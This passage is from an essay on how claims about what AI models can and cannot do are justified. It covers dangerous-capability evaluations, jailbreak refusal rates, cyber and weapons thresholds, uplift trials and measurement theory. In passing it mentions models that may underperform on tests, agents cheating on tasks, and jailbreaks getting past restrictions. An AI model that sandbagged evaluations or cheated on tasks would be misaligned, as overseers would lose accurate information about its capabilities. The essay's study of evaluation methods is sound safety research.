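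Attackers also look for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold from another team, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The model is old, but the example shows how wrong a negative claim can be when it rests on one scaffold. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the tester concludes that a model can't do a task if it fails under all the chosen conditions, which is too quick for dangerous tasks.

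Using more prompts helps, but counting runs may overstate how much. If success depends mostly on the wording, 300 runs with ten prompts are closer to ten pieces of evidence than to 300.

Two imaginary programs show that test results alone don't establish what a model can do. The first is a table containing only the correct answers to the 300 sums in a test. It gets a perfect score but can't do any other sum. The second gives wrong answers to those 300 sums and adds correctly in the other 7,800 cases, so it scores zero although it can do most two-digit addition. On the test, the first program looks the same as a model that can do every sum, and the second looks the same as a model that can't add at all. A tester who rules out such programs relies on a belief about how training works.

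Random sampling is a good reply to this. If the tester picks the 300 sums at random after the program is finished, the program's exceptions are extremely unlikely to be exactly those sums. Random sampling can therefore replace a theory, but only when the tester can sample from the relevant population, as with two-digit sums. Nobody can sample from all the prompts, tools and scaffolds that attackers will use over the next two years, because some of them don't exist yet. A model may also perform worse on tests than in ordinary use, and then even a random sample of test questions would be misleading.

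### Arguments for "cannot"

Some negative claims can be established without running the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio. The architecture accepts only text, and nothing in the training data would have taught it to interpret a recording written out as numbers. This conclusion holds for all prompts, including those nobody has thought of, which no number of failed runs could establish.

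Nobody has a comparable theory of why a current model would be unable to plan a chemical attack. Developers therefore combine tests with an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* builds one for computer attacks in three stages:

1. Divide the total risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and argue that a model incapable of the easiest ones will also be incapable of the rest.
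2. Choose *proxy tasks*, which are safer tasks that stand in for the steps of each scenario.
3. Test the model on them and explain why the tests are good enough.

The institute considers this a good argument for models of low capability, but thinks confidence in it should fall as results approach the danger threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly calls for a large margin of safety, because someone may improve a model after its release by giving it a better scaffold. If a model fails even the easy parts of an attack, the tester can be right that the attack is beyond it despite being quite wrong about the best prompt.

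### The assumptions that developers should declare

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind such arguments and to justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for existing models and seven for forecasts about future ones. The table gives the main ones, with the kind of knowledge that would support each:

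| Assumption | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every way the model could cause harm | For misuse, knowledge of what attackers could find. For a model acting on its own, a theory of what the model could find. |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | A theory of the task. For a model acting on its own, also a theory of how it might do the task without the proxy skill. |
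| Testers have elicited the relevant capabilities | For misuse, evidence that testers do better than attackers would. For a model acting on its own, a theory of its limits. |
| Simpler "precursor" capabilities appear well before dangerous ones | A theory of how training produces capabilities |
| Forecasts of the next model's capabilities are accurate | A record of successful forecasts, or a theory of how computing power, data and methods affect capabilities |

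The second assumption, *proxy validity*, is easy to get wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that testers can't directly test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. They can test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam about making a pathogen. A negative claim requires that nobody could make the weapon with a model too weak to help with the exam, not that passing the exam be enough to make the weapon.

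A model could fail to add single digits and still get two-digit sums right if it had memorised them. To rule this out, a tester who uses the first task as a proxy for the second needs a theory of the model as well as of addition.

Easy proxies also become less useful as models improve. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is harmless, but passing it shows little about whether the model is dangerous. Once models pass the easy tests, developers have to use harder tests or expert judgement to support claims that a model can't do something dangerous.

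Barnett and Thiergart think that, for misuse, testers could at least in principle justify the three assumptions about existing models. The testers have to find more of what the model can do than any attacker could, but they don't have to find everything. They may be able to do things attackers can't, such as fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. Comparing testers with attackers then replaces much of the theory of the model. This comparison stops working if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, because attackers can then use the same methods.

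No such comparison can be made for a model that acts on its own, since it might use capabilities that no person knows how to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that current methods can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. This is too strong as a general claim. GPT-2 almost certainly couldn't run a cyberattack by itself, and its failures at far easier tasks are a large part of the evidence. Their argument is much stronger for models that can already do most of the steps of a dangerous task, because a small improvement in elicitation could be enough for them to complete it.

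### "Cannot rule out": GPT-6 Astra

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), a talk about evaluation work he did at Anthropic, Duvenaud said that it is really hard to support a claim that a model won't be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions. A developer can respond by not making the claim. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released.

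Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI based the August statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. The tests only had to be strong enough that OpenAI could no longer defend the negative claim; they didn't have to show that Astra met either condition.

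On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced this with the claim that Astra does reach the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have encountered these flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of the protected area of a well-defended browser and, starting from an ordinary user account, gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

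Extending the result from these systems to "many" critical ones assumes that the tested browser and operating system are representative of well-protected software, and that Astra would need no more human help with other systems. Power stations and banks also use other kinds of software, so these assumptions could be wrong. But the evidence is strong, because the new flaws and working attacks are hard to explain by luck or memory, and overestimating Astra's ability would lead only to more caution than necessary.

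OpenAI accepted that Astra can carry out serious attacks, but to release the model it still needed a negative claim, that malicious users can't get Astra to carry out such attacks through the product. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. That exaggerates the danger, because one refusal makes another more likely, and OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring to the model's own refusals. Even so, the company has to assume that its testers found the kinds of jailbreak that attackers will find.

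### "Does not cross the threshold": Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has made the harder kind of claim about chemical and biological weapons, using two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make new ones.

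In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The system card, *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers a public version of the model with more safeguards, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1.

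*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, examines the evidence for the second conclusion. Most of that evidence came from sessions in which experts and non-experts worked with the model on weapons-related problems. The experts thought the model lacked strategic judgement, original ideas at an expert's level and a good sense of when its technical advice was reliable. Anthropic inferred that the model couldn't replace a leading specialist. This inference assumes that the experts' judgements were representative and that the experts got the model to perform as well as it could.

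The reviewers doubt both assumptions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three commented on chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspect it would have scored higher with more tokens. They also object that Anthropic reports no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it gave outsiders access to a similar version of the model to assess other risks.

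Even so, the reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2, but they think Anthropic's methods will be too shallow for stronger models. It is reasonable to hold both views. The experts found specific weaknesses that bear directly on the threshold, which is better evidence than a low score on a loosely related exam. But three people's failure to get good advice about chemical weapons is weak evidence about what a determined team could get in a year. Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint months earlier in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with releasing that model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

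The result also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company changed the definition of CB-2 in 2026. The earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, whereas the new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the new standard is harder to meet, a finding that a model "does not cross CB-2" now rules out less than it did, even if the models haven't changed. This is meaning-dependence, and in practice it complicates comparisons between findings from before and after the change.

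A third kind of negative finding relies on comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't cross its threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, calls this a *relative capability assessment*. This method takes little work and is often sensible, but any mistake about the stronger model also affects the conclusion about the weaker one. It also assumes that a model with lower test scores is no better at the dangerous task. That assumption is false for the model that drops carries, which does worse than its rival on two-digit sums but better on longer ones.

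### What a user can do with the model

CB-1 is about what people can do with a model's help, which may be more or less than the model can do by itself. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from a Washington think tank, puts the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes itself, to accomplish. The usual measure is *uplift*:

uplift = P(user succeeds with the model) − P(user succeeds without it)

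A user who understands carrying could get every two-digit sum right with the model that drops carries, by asking it only for single-digit sums and keeping track of the carries themselves. The user and the model can add two-digit numbers together, but the model provides no uplift because the user could add them without it. A model may also be able to explain a laboratory procedure that a novice still cannot carry out with its help, because the novice asks it the wrong questions or contaminates the samples.

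The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to investigate what users can do. A *bottleneck assessment* tests whether the model can supply one skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. This assumes the experts have identified the right obstacle. In a *threat simulation*, novices with and without the model attempt a harmless version of a whole sequence of steps. This requires no assumption about which step is the obstacle, but it takes much longer and needs many participants.

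Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 novices, using models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 novices with access to a model (5.2%) completed the full set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The trial showed no sign that the models helped novices finish the work.

The result is weaker evidence that the models didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, and an increase of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The study would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The result also applies only to the models tested and to people with that much training and time. A government could reasonably take it as a reason to doubt that high scores on biology exams translate directly into danger,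 but not as evidence that novices can't make a weapon with a model from late 2026.

### Precaution and its cost

A developer who can't support either "can" or "cannot" still has to decide whether to use safeguards. Suppose there is a probability q that a model has a dangerous capability, safeguards would prevent harm H if it does, and they cost K. The safeguards are worth having if qH is greater than K. If q is 10%, H only has to be more than ten times K, and the harm from a biological attack could be far greater than that. A developer can therefore have good reason to treat a model as dangerous while believing that it probably isn't.

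According to the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, and released it under stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. Later that year, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model might reach the High level of cyber capability, the one below Critical.

Precaution still requires a theory, because somebody has to estimate q. Testers can't strictly rule out every danger in any model, so a rule requiring safeguards whenever there was any doubt would apply even to GPT-2. The case for precaution is strongest when, as with Astra in August, a model already does most of what a dangerous task requires and nobody can explain what would stop it from doing the rest.

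Precautions against dangerous capabilities can cause considerable disruption. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of the development and release. OpenAI also warned users that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks not obviously related to security. Barnett and Thiergart would accept much more disruption. They propose that regulators could halt development if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions, and they say nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions for models that act on their own.

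Precaution can also create risks. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Until then, most defenders cannot use these capabilities to find and repair flaws in their own systems, while attackers may find the same flaws by other means.

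## What would make a background theory adequate

A developer who estimates the risk that a model could carry out an attack has to rely on some theory of the model, and a poor theory can make the estimate far too low. There is no agreed standard for when such a theory is good enough. But older work on psychological tests, scientific models and explanation suggests that a background theory is adequate for a capability claim if:

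1. it specifies what the system is and which conditions matter;
2. it predicts both successes and failures on tasks that nobody used to build it;
3. it separates the claim from rival explanations of the same results;
4. its predictions still hold when somebody deliberately changes the system or its conditions; and
5. it specifies where it stops applying, including after an update to the model.

The theory can be simple. "This model adds each column and drops the carry" could pass all five tests once the tester adds the model's version, the prompt and the settings.

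### Testing a theory and a measurement together

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed qualities such as anxiety, for which psychologists have no fully trustworthy measure to check a new test against. They called such a quality a *construct* and argued that it gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws linking constructs to one another and to things people can observe.

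In one of their examples, students with high scores on a test also tend to have sweaty palms after hearing that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would be upset too. The psychologist therefore looks for results that the two explanations predict differently. If students with high scores also seem tense to their friends, but the scores are almost unrelated to career aims, ambition becomes a much less likely explanation.

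The theory that a model drops the carry also forms a small network. It implies that the model will fail every two-digit sum with a carry from the units, that each wrong answer will be 10 too low, and that the model will answer 355 to 127 + 238 instead of 365. Checking the last prediction severely tests the theory, because the model could give hundreds of other wrong answers. A theory on which the model simply has a 55% chance of getting any sum right makes none of these predictions.

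A rival theory might be that the model has trouble with large digits, which are more common in sums that need a carry. A tester can separate the two theories with 29 + 30, which has a 9 but no carry, and 25 + 15, which has smaller digits and a carry. If the model drops carries, it will get the first sum right but answer 30 instead of 40 to the second. If large digits are the problem, it should do better on the second sum than on the first.

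Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about different kinds of behaviour than to those about very similar behaviour, because a rival theory is less likely to get all the varied predictions right. A correct prediction about invoices therefore supports the carry theory more than a correct prediction about another hundred plain sums. A theory that only listed the answers the model had already given would predict nothing. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* borrows a useful standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a pattern is real if a description of it is shorter than the data and predicts clearly better than chance.

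If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or how the tester ran the experiment, as Duhem would have expected. Cronbach and Meehl let the tester revise the theory but then require new data. Otherwise, the tester could keep adding exceptions until the theory fitted every chance feature of the first sample.

Few people have met this standard. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's programme, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. AI testers have a similar problem. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and fewer than one in six used a statistical test to support their comparisons.

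### What would have happened otherwise

A theory can predict well without identifying a cause. When a barometer falls, a storm is more likely, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. The philosopher James Woodward therefore holds that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if someone had intervened to change things. Suppose a model makes mistakes in addition because it drops carries. By Woodward's standard, "longer sums are harder" is a poor explanation of its mistakes, because extra digits cause no errors unless they add a carry.

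Cronbach and Meehl also valued interventions, such as coaching pupils for a test of mental ability. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. A tester can use fine-tuning in the same way, by training a model on sums in the benchmark's format and then giving it word problems and invoices. If only the benchmark score rises, the tester has reason to doubt that the benchmark measures addition in general.

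According to Woodward, a generalisation can explain something without holding under every intervention. For example, a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched only up to a limit, but the law is still useful within that limit. Similarly, a theory of a model might hold only for two-digit sums in English without tools. The tester should state such limits before running the test, because otherwise any failure could be dismissed afterwards as outside the theory's range.

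After an update, the old theory may still be right, but it needs new evidence. The quickest check is to retest the predictions least likely to hold if the theory were false. For the carry theory, ten sums with carries would be enough to show whether something important had changed, since the theory implies that the model will get all ten wrong. A theory that also explained how training had produced the fault might predict whether the update would remove it.

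### Adequate for which purpose?

Scientists often use models they know are false in some respects. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that they should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She is writing about scientific models, such as climate simulations, but her argument applies equally well to theories of AI models. Whether a model is adequate depends on its target, its user, the method, the circumstances and the goal taken together. A very accurate mathematical model may still explain nothing to its users because its equations are too complex. The full list of a language model's weights is likewise accurate but too complex to explain anything to its users.

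Parker distinguishes succeeding in a single instance from being very likely to succeed in a type of use. A theory that happens to predict one model's score correctly has succeeded in a single instance. For a regulator who plans to apply the theory to every new model, it is adequate only if it is very likely to predict each model's score correctly.

A theory can be adequate for ranking models but not for ruling out a danger. Suppose testers believe that their prompts bring out nearly everything a model can do, but in fact the prompts bring out only a tenth of its true success rate at an attack:

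| Model | Estimated success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.2% | 2% |
| C | 0.5% | 5% |

The ranking is correct, so a customer who wants the model that is best at finding security flaws will still choose the right one. But if the danger threshold is 1%, the testers will clear all three models, two of them wrongly. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can be disastrous when testers compare each model with a fixed threshold.

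The theory that GPT-2 can't process audio because its architecture accepts only text is adequate for ruling out that capability, but it doesn't help rank text-only models.

Climate scientists already treat models differently for different purposes. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

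Parker also considers purposes for which a direct test is undesirable or impossible. Nobody wants to wait for an accident at a nuclear reactor to test a simulation of how radioactive material would spread. Scientists can test the simulation on other materials in other places, but if the ground there is flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success gives only weak support for using the simulation at the reactor. Someone who tests an AI model on harmless chemistry problems in place of dangerous ones faces a similar problem.

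One solution is to choose a less demanding purpose. Joel Katzav, whom Parker discusses, proposed using climate models only to identify "real possibilities", which are roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker accepts this as another purpose for which a model may be adequate. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

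Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that judging data by its purpose can fail when the people who generate the data and the people who use it are separate. Her example is from research on microbes, but the same separation is common in AI. Benchmark makers don't know whether a reader will use their scores to choose a chatbot or to decide whether a model is dangerous. They can still publish the conditions and assumptions behind the scores so that readers can judge whether the scores suit their purpose.

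### Forecasts of new models

It is especially hard to predict a new model's results before anybody has tested it, because the forecaster can't adjust the theory to fit. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports an early step towards such predictions. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to recognise whether a review was positive or negative. The versions had similar accuracy on familiar kinds of review, but their results on tests of eight narrower capabilities strongly predicted how well they did on unfamiliar kinds. This suggests that a theory of the relevant skills can improve on a plain average. However, the versions differed only in the random starting point of their training, so they were far more alike than two generations of a commercial model.

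More recent predictions have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues used demand scales to predict success on new benchmarks fairly well, but they first had to fit a separate program to each model's results on other questions, so their method can't forecast how a model will perform if nobody has tested it. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but this did not hold in general.

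Forecasts based on trends are easier to make but hard to check. Suppose a forecaster expects METR's time horizon to double every four months. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, ran from 5 to 40 hours. That range spans three doublings, or a year of progress at the forecast rate, so two forecasts almost a year apart could both fall inside it. The rule for counting cheating matters even more, since the gap between METR's highest and lowest estimates is equivalent to a year and a half of progress. A forecaster who didn't choose the rule in advance could claim success with almost any result.

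METR also used the long-term trend to help judge how capable Sol was, so that judgement can't count as independent evidence for the trend.

### Do testers need the theory before they can test it?

A general objection is that testers need a theory to know what a score measures, but they need scores to find out whether the theory is true. If neither can come first, it seems they can never justify either.

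People who wanted to measure temperature faced the same problem. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they dealt with it in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the main steps of his argument. We can't observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law:

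X = f(Y)

Here X is the temperature and Y is the height of the column. To check the law by experiment, we would have to know both X and Y, but we can't know X without the law.

Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol or water agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers had set them to 0 and 100 there. But when the mercury thermometer showed 50, the alcohol one showed 44 and the water one showed 26.

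In 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to test which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts would mix to a temperature halfway between the two, which a correct thermometer should show as 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. Mercury came closest with 38.6, while alcohol showed 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which John Dalton and others rejected.

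In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which Chang calls *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, one mercury thermometer showed 354 and another, made of a different glass, showed 360.5. Air thermometers with different densities of air agreed to within 0.3 degrees at temperatures up to about 340°C.

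Regnault used an imperfect instrument, the mercury thermometer, to help build a better one. His air thermometer contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held little air, mercury was fairly reliable at those lower temperatures, and Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed.

Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Researchers start from knowledge they suspect is imperfect, use it to learn more, and then correct the starting point with what they learned. NYU's notes repeat his comparison to scratched glasses, through which he can still see well enough to notice the scratches. The process never produces a final proof. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point he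 had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

AI testers can proceed in the same way, starting with comparability. They can check whether a test gives the same result when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording. Some of the tests in Jo and Wilson's experiment failed this check and would need work before anyone could build a theory on them.

Suppose a tester then runs a better test of two-digit addition and finds that nearly all the failures involve carries. The tester concludes that the model drops carries, and writes a second test of only such sums. The model unexpectedly gets 25 + 25 and a few other common sums right. This suggests that it has memorised them, so the tester revises the theory and tests it on fresh sums, some common and some rare. The first theory was wrong, but without it the tester would have had no reason to write the test that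 exposed the mistake.

Agreement between tests is stronger evidence if the tests don't share the same weaknesses. NYU's notes describe how, in 1837, Claude Pouillet extended the temperature scale to the extreme cold at which mercury freezes. He showed that the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and the electric current from a pair of metals gave consistent results. Agreement between three benchmarks that a model has seen in training would be much weaker evidence. Combining new sums, the pattern of wrong answers and an intervention on the model's activations would be better, although more than one circuit may still fit the results.

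### Models that change within months

Chang's history supports the claim that circularity need not prevent progress, but AI testers can't count on progress at the same rate because the models they test change quickly. More than 70 years passed between De Luc's mixtures and Regnault's air thermometers, and water did not change during that time. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, had a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview to test within about a month.

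The lecture notes compare epistemic iteration to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. The method can fail if the first guess is bad or if someone changes the equation between steps. The second case resembles what happens when a developer replaces a model while testers are still correcting their theory of it.

A theory of tasks can outlast a theory of one model, because whether a sum involves a carry does not depend on which model is given it. Researchers can also study a model with public weights for as long as they like, and Kantamneni and Tegmark learned a good deal from GPT-J when it was already old. It is unclear how much of what such studies find also applies to newer models.

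Capability also differs from temperature in that using a test can make it less valid, because developers see benchmarks and may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Regnault could also assume that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation, so if two thermometers in the same water disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. But if a model gets 95% of plain sums right and 60% of word problems, both figures may be correct, because they describe its behaviour under different conditions. The tester then has to decide whether to improve the tests or divide "can add" into several claims.

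### Three claims compared

The table applies the five tests to claims about a current model. A "day-long" task would take a person about eight hours, and a "novel attack" is a new kind of attack on a well-protected computer system.

| Test of the theory | "Adds two-digit numbers" | "Completes day-long software tasks" | "Cannot carry out a novel attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies the system and conditions | Easily: version, prompt, settings and tools | Mostly, but the scaffold, token limit and rule on cheating can all change the result | Poorly, because attackers may use prompts and scaffolds that don't exist yet |
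| Predicts unused tasks | Yes, with a random sample of the 8,100 sums | Partly, since there are few long tasks to check | Only on substitutes, such as known flaws and simulated networks |
| Separates rival explanations | Yes: memory, dropped carries and real addition predict different answers | Partly, if testers read the record for cheating and memorised solutions | With difficulty: inability, refusal and poor elicitation all lead to failure |
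| Survives interventions | Testers can change the digits, the wording or the activations | Testers can change the requirements or the starting code | Doubtful, since a new scaffold can turn most failures into successes, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo |
| Specifies its limits | Two-digit sums, this version | Similar tasks with the same scaffold, this version | Hard to do without giving up most of the claim |

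A theory behind the addition claim can easily pass every test. Whether a theory behind the software claim is adequate depends on how someone wants to use the claim. METR's lowest estimate for Sol implies that it would complete somewhat more than half of eight-hour tasks, but the confidence interval is so wide that the true figure could be below half. This is good enough for a company that wants to try Sol on such tasks and check the results, but not for one that plans to use the software unchecked.

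The third claim fares worst because its purpose is the most demanding. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a test must be proven before it is used in practice, and would let an unproven test serve only as a source of suggestions. By that standard, a series of failed attacks can suggest what is difficult for a strong model, but it can't by itself justify removing safeguards.

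## Whether truth or only justification depends on the theory

An adequate theory of a model gives a tester good grounds for saying what the model can do. This is evidence-dependence, and Jo and Wilson need only this to argue in *Position* that evaluators should begin by defining capability. Truth-dependence would be much more surprising, because if a tester had no theory, there would be no fact about whether the model can add.

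The computer scientist John McCarthy came close to defending this view. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) holds that some everyday concepts are meaningful only within an approximate theory. In its example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames him for not putting his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that he fell because he didn't bend his knees. McCarthy thinks they can agree because they share a theory of skiing. His earlier memo, *Definitions Relative to an Approximate Theory* (1975), says this theory treats the skier's will, his body and the outside world as separate systems that affect one another. The memo concludes that the sentence about bending his knees has no meaning as a sentence about the world itself, and suggests that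 beliefs about what someone "can" do rest on theories of the same kind.

McCarthy did not apply this to tests of language models, but one can build an argument for truth-dependence from it:

1. "M can do T" is true only if M would succeed at T in the relevant conditions and in the relevant way.
2. Only a theory of M settles which conditions and which ways of succeeding are relevant.
3. If nothing settles this, "M can do T" is neither true nor false.
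4. Therefore, without a theory of M, "M can do T" is neither true nor false.

Premise 1 is hard to reject. Even someone who accepts lucky or copied answers can agree with it by treating every way of succeeding as relevant.

Premise 3 is too strong. A program that always prints "57" is right for only 38 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. It can't add under any reasonable choice of conditions, so we don't have to choose among them. McCarthy similarly holds that a machine believes something if every reasonably good way of ascribing beliefs to it includes that belief. The argument can therefore apply only where reasonable choices give different results, as with the model that adds correctly only after three worked examples.

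For those cases, everything depends on premise 2.

### The realist reply

A realist would say that once a tester has stated the conditions and the criteria for success, there is a fact about what the model would do, whether or not anyone knows it. Suppose the prompt is always "What is x + y?", the software always picks the most likely token, and only the exact sum counts as correct. A tester who has tried 200 pairs doesn't know how the model would answer the other 7,900, but the weights already determine those answers. If the software samples at random, the weights and settings determine the probability of each answer.

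McCarthy himself accepts much of this. He writes that a program's structure determines what it will do in any environment, and that with the complete listing we could find this out by simulation, without using the concept of belief. His *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines* (1981) rejects Dennett's claim that logic constrains only how we can defensibly describe things, not the things themselves, and replies that logic constrains what machines can do. For example, a model that can print only 100 different answers can't get every two-digit sum right, whatever theory we have of the model, because these sums have 179 different answers.

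McCarthy's reason for tying some claims to a theory is that we often can't change one thing and leave everything else alone. He imagines a theory in which a quantity u depends on three others:

u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5

If x, y and z are all 1, then within the theory it is true that u would be 5 if x were 2. But in the world, changing x to 2 might also change y to 3, and then u might not be 5. Similarly, nobody can repeat the pupil's fall with bent knees and everything else the same. A tester, however, can rerun a model with one word of the prompt changed and the same weights, temperature and tools, so McCarthy's reason is weak for most claims about what a model would do with a different input.

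The case that truth depends on the theory, and not only justification, is stronger for claims about a different version of the model. Suppose a developer says that a model could plan an attack if fine-tuning had not taught it to refuse. Many sets of weights might count as "the same model without the refusals", and some might plan better than others. To choose between them, the developer needs a theory of which parts of the network produce refusals and which produce plans. The developer can avoid this problem by making the claim about a version that exists, such as the one saved before the model learned to refuse.

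A more cautious approach limits the claim to the test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, because several incompatible accounts of a model's internal workings can fit the same observations. Capability claims are then relative to a protocol but not to a theory. A realist doesn't have to limit them this way, because the claim that a model would get all 8,100 sums right is true or false even if no protocol includes them all.

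### The contextualist reply

The realist assumes that somebody has stated the conditions. People rarely state them in ordinary conversation, but a contextualist would say that the speakers' purposes usually make their meaning clear enough.

Schwarz gives the example of Charley, who can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. "Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece" is true if we are asking whether he has the skill, and false if we are asking whether he could set out to play Eddie's favourite. By contrast, when people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they don't mean that he can choose to finish in exactly that time. To decide what a speaker means, we need to know what the speaker is interested in, and a theory of Bolt's muscles would not help with that.

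This is a good reason to reject premise 2. The customer who needs a bookkeeping product and the government worried about stolen weights can mean different things by "can add" even if they agree completely about how the model works.

A theory sometimes helps determine what a speaker means, but this is only meaning-dependence. For example, if a company wants a model that calculates sums instead of reciting them, its idea of calculating may come from a theory of how computers or people work.

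Speakers may also have no definite purpose. Someone who says "this model can add" may never have thought about word problems, so it may be unsettled whether the claim covers them. A theory of the model would not settle this, so the speaker has to decide.

### Capabilities relative to an evaluator

In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) also treat capability claims as relative, but to an evaluator instead of a theory. They compare intelligence to randomness. A coin toss is random enough to be fair when the observer has only eyesight to go on, but not when the observer has sensors and a computer fast enough to calculate how the coin will land. They argue that a claim of intelligence is likewise meaningful only with respect to a particular class of evaluators.

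They define a capability μ as a distribution over questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator e puts questions to a model g and then either accepts it as the real thing or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell the two apart is:

dist_e(g, μ) = |P(e accepts g) − P(e accepts μ)|

Here is how three evaluators would do with the model that drops the carry:

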